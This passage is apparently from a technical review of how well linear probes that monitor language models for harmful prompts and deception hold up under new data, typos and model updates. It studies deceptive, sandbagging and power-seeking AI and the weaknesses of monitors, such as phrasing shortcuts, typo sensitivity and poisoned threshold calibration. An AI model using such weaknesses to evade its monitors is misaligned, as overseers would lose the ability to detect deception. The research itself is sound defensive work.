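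*Coup probes*, from 2023, measured recall at a fixed 1% FPR and found much smaller losses. Its probe for theft advice, which caught all 46 unmodified test answers, also generalised to every change of format, including stories and text with dots in place of spaces. Recall fell most on French translations, which the post attributes to Llama2-7B-Chat's poor French. A linear classifier trained for comparison on BERT, a much smaller language model, caught none of the 48 answers with dots and none of the 32 in French.

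This test was easier than Google's for several reasons. Both the instructions and the answers were at most 64 tokens long, so the probe was unlikely to miss a harmful passage among harmless text, and it took the maximum over tokens anyway. The answers also kept the same subject, advice on theft, in every version. The changes seem to have applied only to the theft answers, while the threshold still came from ordinary harmless ones. If dots or French raised the score of any text, harmful or not, the increase would have counted as better recall. A fairer test would have changed the harmless answers too and measured the FPR on them.

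The post gives a 10% chance that some of its results are wrong, and about a 50% chance that a probe of this kind, at 1% FPR, would catch the first real attempt by an AI system to seize power. The second figure is a guess about a far harder distribution shift.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested probes under a larger shift. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples and tested them on six datasets, which ranged from medical records to attempts to get harmful answers in several languages. The best probes had a mean AUROC of about 0.91 on these datasets, close to that of monitors built from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At 1% FPR, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases. In a summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report about 55% for the strongest baseline, Llama-3.3-70B prompted to classify the text.

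The 43% recall at 1% FPR on new data doesn't show how much recall fell, because McKenzie and colleagues report accuracy rather than recall for the synthetic data. Training on one language, length, tone or style of synthetic data and testing on another made no significant difference to accuracy, a result that would have been a poor guide to the 43% recall on new data.

McKenzie and colleagues also set their thresholds differently from Google. They report recall at 1% FPR for each test set, with the threshold set on that set's own low-stakes texts. A deployed probe would have to use a threshold chosen in advance. Their probes tended to underestimate the stakes on the new datasets, so a threshold chosen on the synthetic data could have missed more cases than the thresholds behind the 43% figure, though with fewer false alarms.

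Some of the missing recall may be due to the labels. GPT-4o labelled the test data, and people agreed with its labels 86.7% of the time and with one another 77.6% of the time. Even a few wrong labels can matter at 1% FPR. Suppose 3% of the texts labelled low-stakes in a test set are really high-stakes. A perfect probe gives these texts high scores, and they count as false alarms. To reach 1% FPR, the threshold has to exclude two thirds of them, which also excludes about two thirds of the correctly labelled high-stakes texts. The measured recall would be about 33%, with an AUROC of 0.985. McKenzie and colleagues discarded ambiguous texts, which should have removed many such errors, but a monitor that uses far more compute had 55% recall, which also suggests that the task or its labels are part of the problem.

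Sample size is another limit. One test set, of conversations between doctors and patients, has 86 texts, half of them low-stakes. One false alarm among those 43 is an FPR of more than 2%, so the threshold for 1% FPR has to be above the score of every low-stakes text, and a single low-stakes text with an unusually high score could determine the recall.

Probes that used the highest token score, or the highest average over 40 tokens, did worse overall than those that used every token, probably because the evidence is spread over the conversation. Even a probe that used every token had some trouble with mixed content. It gave a request for instructions on harassing people a lower score when that request followed one for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona.

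He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tried a compromise between the average and the maximum. Their linear probe averages scores over windows of 16 tokens and then averages the eight highest windows, so one alarming word in a harmless biology question has less influence. They also penalise uneven scores on harmless training examples. On conversations about biological weapons, recall at 1% FPR was about 36% higher in relative terms than with strong earlier probes that also work while the text is still being written. A gain of that size would raise a recall of 50% to 68%. On the high-stakes test sets of McKenzie and colleagues, the method was slightly worse than the best alternative. He, Sel and colleagues suggest that this is partly because those texts are shorter, averaging about 300 tokens rather than 3,000. The best pooling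 rule therefore depends on how long the texts are and how much of each text is harmful.

### When a whole dataset is new

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests a logistic regression probe on Llama-3.1-8B by leaving out one dataset at a time, training on the rest and testing on the one left out. These are its recall figures at two fixed thresholds:

| Kind of input | Recall at threshold 0.5 | Recall at threshold 0.9 |
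| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | 69.7% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 71.2% | 59.5% |
| Indirect attacks | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Attacks on agents that use tools | 99.2% | 91.5% |

A fixed threshold can give a different FPR on each dataset, so these figures aren't comparable with McKenzie and colleagues' 43%. The best threshold also varied widely depending on which dataset was left out, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which threshold suits a new kind of input. Separate text classifiers had uneven recall too. LlamaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether text is safe, caught 97% of the harmful requests but only 29% of the jailbreaks.

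The false positive rate can change as much as recall. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, trained a linear probe on Llama-2-7B-chat and set its threshold for a 5% false positive rate on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. The probe then flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users, about four times the intended rate. Setting the threshold on real traffic corrects this, but the threshold is then higher, so the probe detects fewer attacks. Across the four detectors in the study, including the linear probe, recall at the corrected thresholds varied greatly among twelve families of jailbreak. For some families, recall was low even though AUROC was high.

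## Do deception probes keep their recall outside the situations they were trained on?

A lie may not be recognisable from its wording, whereas a request for help with a cyberattack usually is. For example, "I don't know" is a lie only if the model knows the answer, so a deception probe has to detect a difference in the model that may not appear in the text. Some probes have done this almost perfectly in situations far from their training data, but in other tests a probe of the same design has ranked lies as less deceptive than honest answers.

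### The strongest result

The best-known success comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, in which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B with pairs of examples. As *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains, both examples in a pair contain the same factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale. Before the statement, one example tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe learns to predict which instruction the model was given from its activations on the statement. Training skips the last five tokens so that the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

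These statements are off-policy data, because the experimenters insert them as if the model had written them. This keeps the wording identical within each pair, so a probe can't use it to tell the two examples apart. But it also means the probe's training data contains no cases where the model itself chose to lie.

The test scenarios were much more elaborate. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes one in which the model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip. If it trades on the tip against company policy, its boss asks whether it had inside information. In another scenario, the model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

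Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception, and reported that it then caught at least 96% of deceptive answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, replicated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that calibrates the threshold. Correcting it reduced recall to 73.2%. AUROC is computed across all thresholds, so this kind of error can't be detected from it, even when it is as high as 0.999.

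### Which harmless answers set the threshold

The 1% false positive rate applies only to ordinary chat, while AUROC compares deceptive answers with honest ones from the same kind of scenario. Those honest answers may score well above ordinary chat because, for example, an honest trading bot has also just discussed an insider tip with its boss.

Suppose the normally distributed scores in the earlier model average 0 for ordinary chat, 1.5 for honest answers in the scenario, and 4.08 for deceptive answers. The AUROC within the scenario is then about 0.97.

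| Threshold set for 1% FPR on | Threshold | False alarms on ordinary chat | False alarms on honest answers in the scenario | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat | 2.33 | 1% | 20% | 96% |
| Honest answers in the scenario | 3.83 | 0.01% | 1% | 60% |

The first threshold makes sense for a general chatbot, where tempting scenarios are rare and most false alarms come from ordinary chat. For an agent that constantly handles confidential information, it could flag a fifth of honest answers.

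There is some evidence that real probes have this problem. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on Google's Gemma 2 9B with the original pair of instructions, and the probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about the Boeing 737 MAX from a model instructed to protect Boeing's reputation. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies scored the same answer as honest.

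### Tests on other kinds of lie

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained logistic regression probes on three kinds of deception and tested each probe on all three. One dataset has factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely, and another has role-play that calls for deception. The third comes from MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure to contradict what it says in a neutral setting. Each dataset has 2,000 examples. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, Gemma 3 27B:

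| Trained on | Tested on instructed answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructed answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.15 means that an honest answer scores higher than a deceptive one 85% of the time. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 0.85, but a developer would need labelled examples of the new kind of lie to know that the sign was wrong. Retraining each probe at the layer that worked best for the target data didn't improve average transfer.

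Layer choice had a large effect in another of Kumar's tests, which asked the 27B model to answer in eight styles, such as pirate talk. Without any styled training data, a probe at layer 27 had an average AUROC of 0.485 across these styles, while one at layer 34 averaged about 0.92. Adding four of the styles to the training data at layer 34 raised AUROC on the other four only from 0.92 to 0.98. The change of layer therefore accounts for most of the improvement, although Kumar attributes the low score at layer 27 to narrow training data.

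Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* from lies that open models produced themselves in six settings. Cooney and colleagues summarise its result as near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings, where balanced accuracy is the average of recall and (1 − FPR). Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, give separate figures for four subsets. This is how their logistic regression probe did on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, with activations from two thirds of the way through the model:

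| What the model lies about | AUROC | Recall at threshold 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own identity, when told to convince the user | 0.84 | 99% |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 76% |
| Whether it knows how to do a hazardous task | 0.13 | 0% |

The 76% recall in the third row is not a good result, because the probe must also flag at least about 59% of the honest answers. This follows from its AUROC of 0.31, since recall × (1 − FPR) can't exceed AUROC, as the earlier count of pairs showed.

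Moustafa and colleagues tried a more flexible probe that also uses products of pairs of activation entries, but its average AUROC was slightly lower than the linear probe's. Probes trained and tested on the same subset, using activations after a follow-up question about deception, reached an AUROC of at least 0.82 on all four subsets. The model's activations after such a question therefore did distinguish lies from honest answers, but a probe trained on other data didn't detect the difference.

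In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study with Anthropic researchers, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether they had lied. Unlike probing, fine-tuning changes the model's own computation. The team collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings, then trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half. AUROC was 0.95 on the types used in training but only 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Under the normal model, an AUROC in that range corresponds to catching 6% to 9% of lies at 1% FPR.

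Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and more training didn't help. Whether a detector worked in a new situation depended on superficial resemblance to its training data. A detector trained on one false claim of inability also worked on deliberately weak chess, but one trained on factual lies failed on role-play. These detectors could use far more than a weighted sum of activations, so their failure suggests that linearity isn't the main obstacle.

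### One probe for all lies, or one for each

If different kinds of lies produce different patterns in a model's activations, a developer could train several specialised probes. Natarajan and colleagues tested this with linear probes on Gemma 2 9B. They wrote pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffs, white lies and concealment, along with many other wordings of the general instruction. They tested the probes on ten datasets, including parts of MASK and *Liars' Bench*.

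The original instruction pair gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best probe, chosen on a small validation set, reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe separately for each dataset gave 0.797.

The larger gain relies on hindsight, because the probe was chosen using the test data's labels. The best of 16 probes will also look good partly by luck. To check for this, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are at least partly real.

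A developer who knows which type of lie to expect could choose a probe in advance. On synthetic scenarios, the probe matched to the deception type beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases, but it ranked among the top three in only 8. Even a well-chosen probe performs much worse than one trained on part of the target dataset, which reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Under the normal model, an AUROC of 0.80 means a recall of only about 13% at 1% FPR.

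The wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, while the choice of factual statements explained under 3%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive. The finding would also fit probes that detect which instruction the model received.

### Does a larger model help?

The strongest result came from a 70-billion-parameter model and many of the failures from smaller ones, so size might explain the disagreement. Cooney and colleagues ran the broadest test of this, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They prompted the models to lie about trivia with 64 different prompts and compared four detectors, including a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill design. All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

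Earlier work on truth probes suggests the same. The post *How well do truth probes generalise?* describes about 1,500 linear probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, trained to separate true from false answers in 18 datasets. When tested on a new dataset, 36% of the probes in the middle and later layers kept more than 80% of the accuracy that a probe trained on that dataset would have. In a comment on the post, a researcher who worked on *The Geometry of Truth* reports that transfer seemed better in larger Llama 2 models. But truth is easier to probe for than deception, because a reader who knows the facts can judge it from the text alone.

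Kumar found that probes did not consistently transfer better in larger models. Averaged over the six combinations of different training and test data, AUROC is 0.53 for the 1B model, 0.55 for 4B, 0.58 for 12B and 0.42 for 27B. Another table in the paper gives higher averages for the two largest models, 0.71 for 12B and 0.60 for 27B, but the 27B result is still the lower of the two. Cooney and colleagues also cite earlier work in which probes of the Goldowsky-Dill design did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Instructed lies may be easier to detect in better models, but a single probe may still not work for every kind of lie.

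### Instructed, spontaneous and trained lies

Most training data for deception probes contain lies that the model was told to tell, but a monitor is more useful if it also catches lies that nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) used logistic regression to compare the two kinds of lies in Llama-3.1-70B. In the spontaneous cases, the scenario gave the model an incentive to deceive but did not instruct it to.

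A probe trained on spontaneous lies separated instructed lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.999. Training on instructed lies and testing on spontaneous ones, the direction that matters most for monitoring, gave an AUROC of 0.918. This is good transfer, but under the normal model it means a recall of only about 36% at 1% FPR. The test was also fairly easy, because both datasets came from the same generator and used the same format. In addition, 0.918 was the best result among several combinations of token positions.

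*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely distinguished spontaneous lies from truthful answers. The detector's overall AUROC on DolusChat, a collection of paired truthful and dishonest answers, was still 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

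An overall AUROC can hide such a failure because it is a weighted average over the lies in the test set. If a detector has an AUROC of 1 on instructed lies and 0.5 on spontaneous ones, and 12% of the lies are spontaneous, the overall figure is

0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.94

Lies that a model learned in training are even harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One version believes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but claims to know nothing about the user's gender. These models state the hidden belief in their written reasoning, which is better evidence than usual that the denials are lies.

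Detectors that use activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.50 to 0.65 on trained lies (chance is 0.50). The best of them on trained lies was a new probe that reads the activations when the model answers a question about whether it lied. A language model that read the written reasoning did better, at 0.82, partly because the experimenters had used the same reasoning to check that the models were lying.

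So the type of lie explains more of the disagreement than model size does. Even on the largest models, a probe's good transfer from one set of instructed lies to another is weak evidence that it will detect lies that come from training.

### Does it help to train on the model's own lies?

Off-policy training data might teach a probe the wrong features, since a model may be in a different state when it reads an inserted lie than when it generates one itself. Hopkins and colleagues tried to avoid this by training on lies the models had produced themselves (on-policy data), but their detectors still failed on new types of lies.

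On-policy data can even make a test too easy. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues had three models answer factual questions, first as a helpful assistant and then as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. This gave 8,916 on-policy answers. But every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the prompt.

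In a second test, they placed both answers after the same character prompt. These are the AUROCs of five linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B, with the original answers and with the shared prompt:

| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Role-play with an incentive to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 |
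| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The first row has the same model and training recipe as the strongest result, so model size and architecture can't explain the drop to 0.438. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that many of the probes detect whether an answer follows instructions. When the model is playing a character, the false answer is the one that follows them.

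Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe, in the last row, on examples where the model is told to give the wrong answer, so that obeying no longer goes along with telling the truth. All of its training answers were off-policy. Who wrote the training text therefore seems to matter less than what else differs between honest and deceptive examples. However, they designed both the probe and the test to address the same problem, so an independent test would be better evidence. They also report only AUROC, so the probe's recall at a low FPR is unknown.

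### What counts as deception?

Some probes may fail because the test labels are wrong. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

A model may give a false answer by reflex, without aiming to mislead. One trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be like a stick insect, which misleads predators without planning to.

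The model may also be role-playing. In one MASK scenario, its role is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, which suggests that it was writing fiction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' trading scenario has a similar problem because it also gives the model an elaborate role.

Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. Smith and colleagues think that Gemini may have believed this, in which case the claim wasn't a lie. A probe that didn't flag the claim would then be correct, but the test would count this as a miss.

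Whether a probe has missed a lie depends on the definition of a lie. When a model plays a flat-earther, von Klinski and colleagues count its answer as a lie if it contradicts what the same model states as a helpful assistant. Someone who thinks a model in character has different beliefs would label the same answer as honest, and would prefer a probe that doesn't flag it.

Wrong labels can lower a probe's measured recall. Hopkins and colleagues found that about 25% of their original labels changed when another model, GPT-5, reviewed the examples with full information. If 25% of the positives in a test set aren't lies, a perfect probe would have a measured recall of 75%. Labeling errors could therefore explain a moderate loss of recall, but not the recall of 0% or 10% on two *Liars' Bench* subsets, unless nearly all of the labels there are wrong.

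Bad labels can also make a probe look better than it is. In Kumar's instructed dataset, 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were actually correct, even though the model had been told to lie. The probe separated these from honest answers as well as it separated the real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. It had apparently learned to detect the instruction to lie, which was scored as detecting deception because of how the answers were labelled.

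Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. This weakens earlier negative results as well as positive ones. Their own models are a better test, but the team could include only lies revealed in a model's written reasoning, so a model that also hid its deception there would have been excluded.

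## Why does recall fall when the data change?

A probe can lose recall on new data in two ways. In threshold drift, positives still score higher than negatives, but all scores have dropped, so many positives fall below the old threshold. In ranking loss, some positives no longer score higher than the negatives, so no threshold can separate them. Both problems can cause the same number of missed cases, but a new threshold helps only with drift.

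### A test that separates drift from ranking loss

Suppose that, in the normal model used earlier, harmless texts have a mean score of 0 and harmful ones a mean of 3.97. A threshold of 2.33 then gives 95% recall at 1% FPR. The table shows two ways the data could change.

| | Training data | All scores fall by 1.5 | Only harmful scores fall by 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall at the old threshold | 95% | 56% | 56% |
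| FPR at the old threshold | 1% | 0.007% | 1% |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.960 |
| Threshold that gives 1% FPR | 2.33 | 0.83 | 2.33 |
| Recall at that threshold | 95% | 95% | 56% |

Someone who only counted missed cases would see the same drop to 56%. To find out which failure it is, a developer can collect harmless texts from the new data, reset the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of them, and measure recall again. The recall that returns was lost to drift, and the rest was lost in the ranking:

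total loss = (recall before − recall after reset) + (recall after reset − recall at old threshold)

The first bracket is the ranking loss and the second is the drift. The drift is negative if scores rose, because the old threshold then catches more positives than the reset one, though it also produces more false alarms.

Comparing AUROC before and after the data change is a poor substitute for this test, because drift leaves AUROC unchanged. By this test, the dilution that averaging causes in long prompts and the reversed scores of some deception probes are both ranking losses.

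### Probes that learn the phrasing

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found severe ranking loss in probes for harmful requests. The probes used the last token's activation at the final layer of seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions, with one of two collections of harmful questions. Accuracy on held-out examples from the same datasets was always above 98%.

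They then tested the probes on three datasets that were not in the training data, and summarise the drop in accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points. But each of these datasets contains only one class, so accuracy means different things. Dolly is all harmless, so accuracy there is 1 − FPR, and it fell by 4 to 21 points. HarmBench and AdvBench are all harmful, so accuracy there is recall, and it was 56 to 99 points lower than accuracy on the original data. These are the ranges across the seven models:

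| Harmful training data | FPR on Dolly | Recall on HarmBench | Recall on AdvBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTailsEval | 12–21% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 5–11% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

Drift can't explain the loss of recall. The false positive rate on Dolly is already far above 1%, so bringing it down to 1% would require a higher threshold, which could only reduce recall further. Nine of the 14 probes flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless instructions.

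Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned superficial patterns. As a first check, they trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences, on the same data. Most of these also had over 95% accuracy on held-out examples from the training datasets. A classifier could therefore pass the original test by counting words, but this doesn't show that the probes used the same words.

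In a more direct experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original requests flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of two datasets, the probes flagged at most 17% of them. The probes were therefore responding largely to how a request was phrased. They also responded to trigger words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

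These experiments measure false alarms, so they explain the lost recall only if the new harmful requests are phrased differently from the old ones. They probably are, since the harmful training data are mostly questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench are mostly commands. A probe that learned to treat questions as harmful and commands as harmless would miss most of AdvBench.

A small example shows why training favours such a cue. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is h, which is +1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones. The second is k·s, where s is +1 for questions and −1 for commands, and k is the strength of the phrasing signal. If every harmful training text is a question and every harmless one is a command, then h = s, and with weights a and b the score is

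a·h + b·k·s = (a + b·k)·h

The training loss now depends only on the total a + b·k, and regularisation selects the smallest weights that give this total, which means minimising a² + b². The solution is b = k·a, so phrasing contributes k² times as much to the score as harm does. The difference of means gives the same direction. With k = 2 and a = 1, these are the scores:

| Text | From harm | From phrasing | Score |
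| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful question (in training) | +1 | +4 | +5 |
| Harmless command (in training) | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| Harmful command (new) | +1 | −4 | −3 |
| Harmless question (new) | −1 | +4 | +3 |

The probe is perfect on its training data and ranks the two new kinds of text the wrong way round.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a request was safe, the models classified at least 96% of HarmBench and AdvBench correctly, and nearly all the harmless instructions. Changing the probe's layer or type helped little. Probes at the first, middle and last layers all had less than 50% recall on AdvBench, and a small neural network made about as many mistakes on the cleaned requests as a linear probe.

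Broader training data helps more on some datasets than on others. Wang and colleagues' probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught at most 42% of AdvBench and 29% of HarmBench. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a probe on the same model caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench after training on all the other datasets in an 18-dataset collection. The comparison is rough because the studies used different classifiers and thresholds.

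Shortcuts can also remain in a broad collection of datasets. Six of the datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie* are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so a probe can often infer the label by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the correct dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. Deleting the 16 directions that best identified the datasets raised recall by 21 points on one set of email attacks, but lowered it by 34 points on a set of attacks on tool-using agents and reduced overall accuracy by 1.75 points. Unlike in the example above, the directions that represent harm and dataset identity seem to overlap, so deleting the dataset directions also removes some of the information about harm.

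### Ordinary typos

A probe can become worse at ranking prompts even without a new topic or phrasing. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. The probe reads a single activation, at the end of the user's message. They then added up to five typing slips to each test prompt, such as hitting a neighbouring key in the last word or ending a question with a full stop. The slips changed 3.3 characters on average.

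| | Clean | With typos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 97.4% | 85.4% |

When the prompts contained typos, AUROC fell by about half a point, but the share of malicious prompts missed at 1% FPR rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. David and colleagues reset the threshold for the prompts with typos, so the 12-point drop in recall comes from the probe ranking malicious prompts less reliably above harmless ones. The median score hardly changed in either class, but one malicious prompt in 20 lost at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one harmless prompt in 20 gained at least 0.18. These few prompts have little effect on AUROC but a large effect on recall at 1% FPR. *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, a Zenity Labs blog post about the work, instead describes the whole score distribution as sliding.

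A typo has a large but local effect on the model's activations. It rotates the activation of its own token by 43° to 56° on average, whereas the activations at the end of two unrelated prompts are about 35° apart. The activation's length stays about the same. Ten tokens later, the effect is less than 15% as large. Because this probe reads only one activation, close to the last word, a typo in that word affects it far more than one early in a long message, which has almost no effect.

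If an activation of length R turns by an angle θ, the probe's score before the σ function changes by at most

‖w‖ · 2R · sin(θ/2)

The score changes by that much only if the activation moves exactly along w. A rotation mostly at right angles to w has little effect, which may be why most scores stay about the same.

A small neural network reading the same token as the single-token linear probe lost 12.5 points of recall, while a linear probe that averaged the last 16 tokens lost only 0.9, so the probe's linearity isn't the problem here. Averaging helps less when errors occur throughout the text. With a typo in every second word, the 16-token probe lost 4.5 points and the single-token probe lost 6.9.

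David and colleagues also left out one of the 29 datasets at a time from training, as in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Recall at 1% FPR can be measured on the seven datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts. The linear probe's average recall on these was 38.9%, down from 97.4% when all datasets were in the training data. The threshold was reset on each dataset's own harmless prompts, so this drop is again ranking loss. Recall ranged from 93.5% on one general collection of prompt attacks to 0.5% on AgentDojo, a set of attacks on agents. The AgentDojo figure is unreliable because only about 50 of its 5,000 prompts are harmless.

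Some of the other datasets contain only harmless prompts, including two collections of ordinary tool use. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged 93% and 99.6% of the prompts in these two. Without attacks in the same format, we can't tell whether scores rose overall or the probe stopped ranking attacks above harmless prompts. The result still casts some doubt on the 99% recall for attacks on tool-using agents in *When Benchmarks Lie*. A probe that flags all tool use would also have high recall on those attacks, and none of the paper's five entirely harmless datasets covers tool use, so they can't rule this out.

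### Updating the model under a fixed probe

Drift is easiest to see when the model changes but the prompts don't. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) took probes trained on a base model and tested them after routine updates to that model. Quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, did little harm, but fine-tuning often made the probes unreliable.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold for 1% FPR. They then replaced the model with a newer public version, keeping the probe and threshold fixed. In 18 tests on 16 updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters, the FPR at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have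 missed these changes in FPR.

Here are three of the tests, all on versions of Mistral-7B:

| Update and test data | AUROC | Recall before | Recall after, old threshold | Recall after, reset threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base to chat version, Aegis 2.0 | 0.917 → 0.911 | 40% | 79% | 35% |
| Base to chat version, WildGuardMix | 0.970 → 0.967 | 71% | 89% | 63% |
| Chat version 0.1 to 0.2, WildGuardMix | 0.978 → 0.973 | 74% | 37% | not given |

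In the first row, recall doubled at the old threshold, but the FPR also rose from 1% to 15%. With the threshold reset, recall was slightly lower than before the update. The update therefore made the probe's ranking slightly worse, but scores also drifted upward, which more than offset the effect on recall at the old threshold.

The last row shows downward drift. Recall halved and the FPR fell by about 95%, while AUROC hardly changed. Under the normal model, the small fall in AUROC would lower recall by about 4 points, so a reset should recover most of the 37 points lost. This is only an estimate, and in the second row, recall after the reset was still almost 9 points below its original level even though AUROC fell by less.

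Drift isn't always a uniform shift, because the spread of the scores can change too. If harmless scores are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a fixed threshold T gives

FPR = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

With T = 2.33, μ = 0 and σ = 1, the FPR is 1%. Raising μ to 0.5 increases it to 3.4%, and raising σ to 1.2 as well increases it to 6.4%. Shire and Kim tested a similar calculation that rescales the old scores to the new mean and spread. In the second half of their study, it matched the actual change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 cases, compared with 73% when they used only the change in the mean. The calculation needs scores from after the update, so it can explain the drift but not predict it.

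It is less clear which updates cause drift. The FPR doubled in eight of the first nine tests, which were mostly of updates from a base model to a chat model. It changed that much in only three of the other nine, which were mostly of updates between chat models. But the experimenters also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

### New threshold, new data or new representation

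After drift, the threshold needs to be reset, which requires only harmless prompts and no retraining. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model in the first nine tests and reset the threshold, which brought the average FPR to within 2% of its target. But the stored prompts must all be harmless. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 with high-scoring harmful prompts, the reset probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. A threshold for 1% FPR lets ten of the 1,000 stored prompts score above it, and the harmful prompts took all ten places.

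Even if a developer sets the threshold using harmless prompts from the right traffic, one threshold may not be enough. If scores rise on coding questions and fall on medical ones, a single new threshold can give the intended overall false positive rate and still miss many harmful medical requests. The developer would then need a separate threshold for each kind of traffic, or a better probe.

If a reset doesn't restore recall, the next step is to train a new probe on labelled examples from the new data, using the same activations. High recall on held-out examples would mean the activations still separate the classes and the old probe used the wrong direction. More varied training data could then help. When David and colleagues added random typos to their training prompts, recall on prompts with typos rose from 85.4% to 93.8%, with no loss on clean ones. Retraining would have helped little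 after most of Shire and Kim's updates, because refitting the probe typically changed AUROC by less than 0.01.

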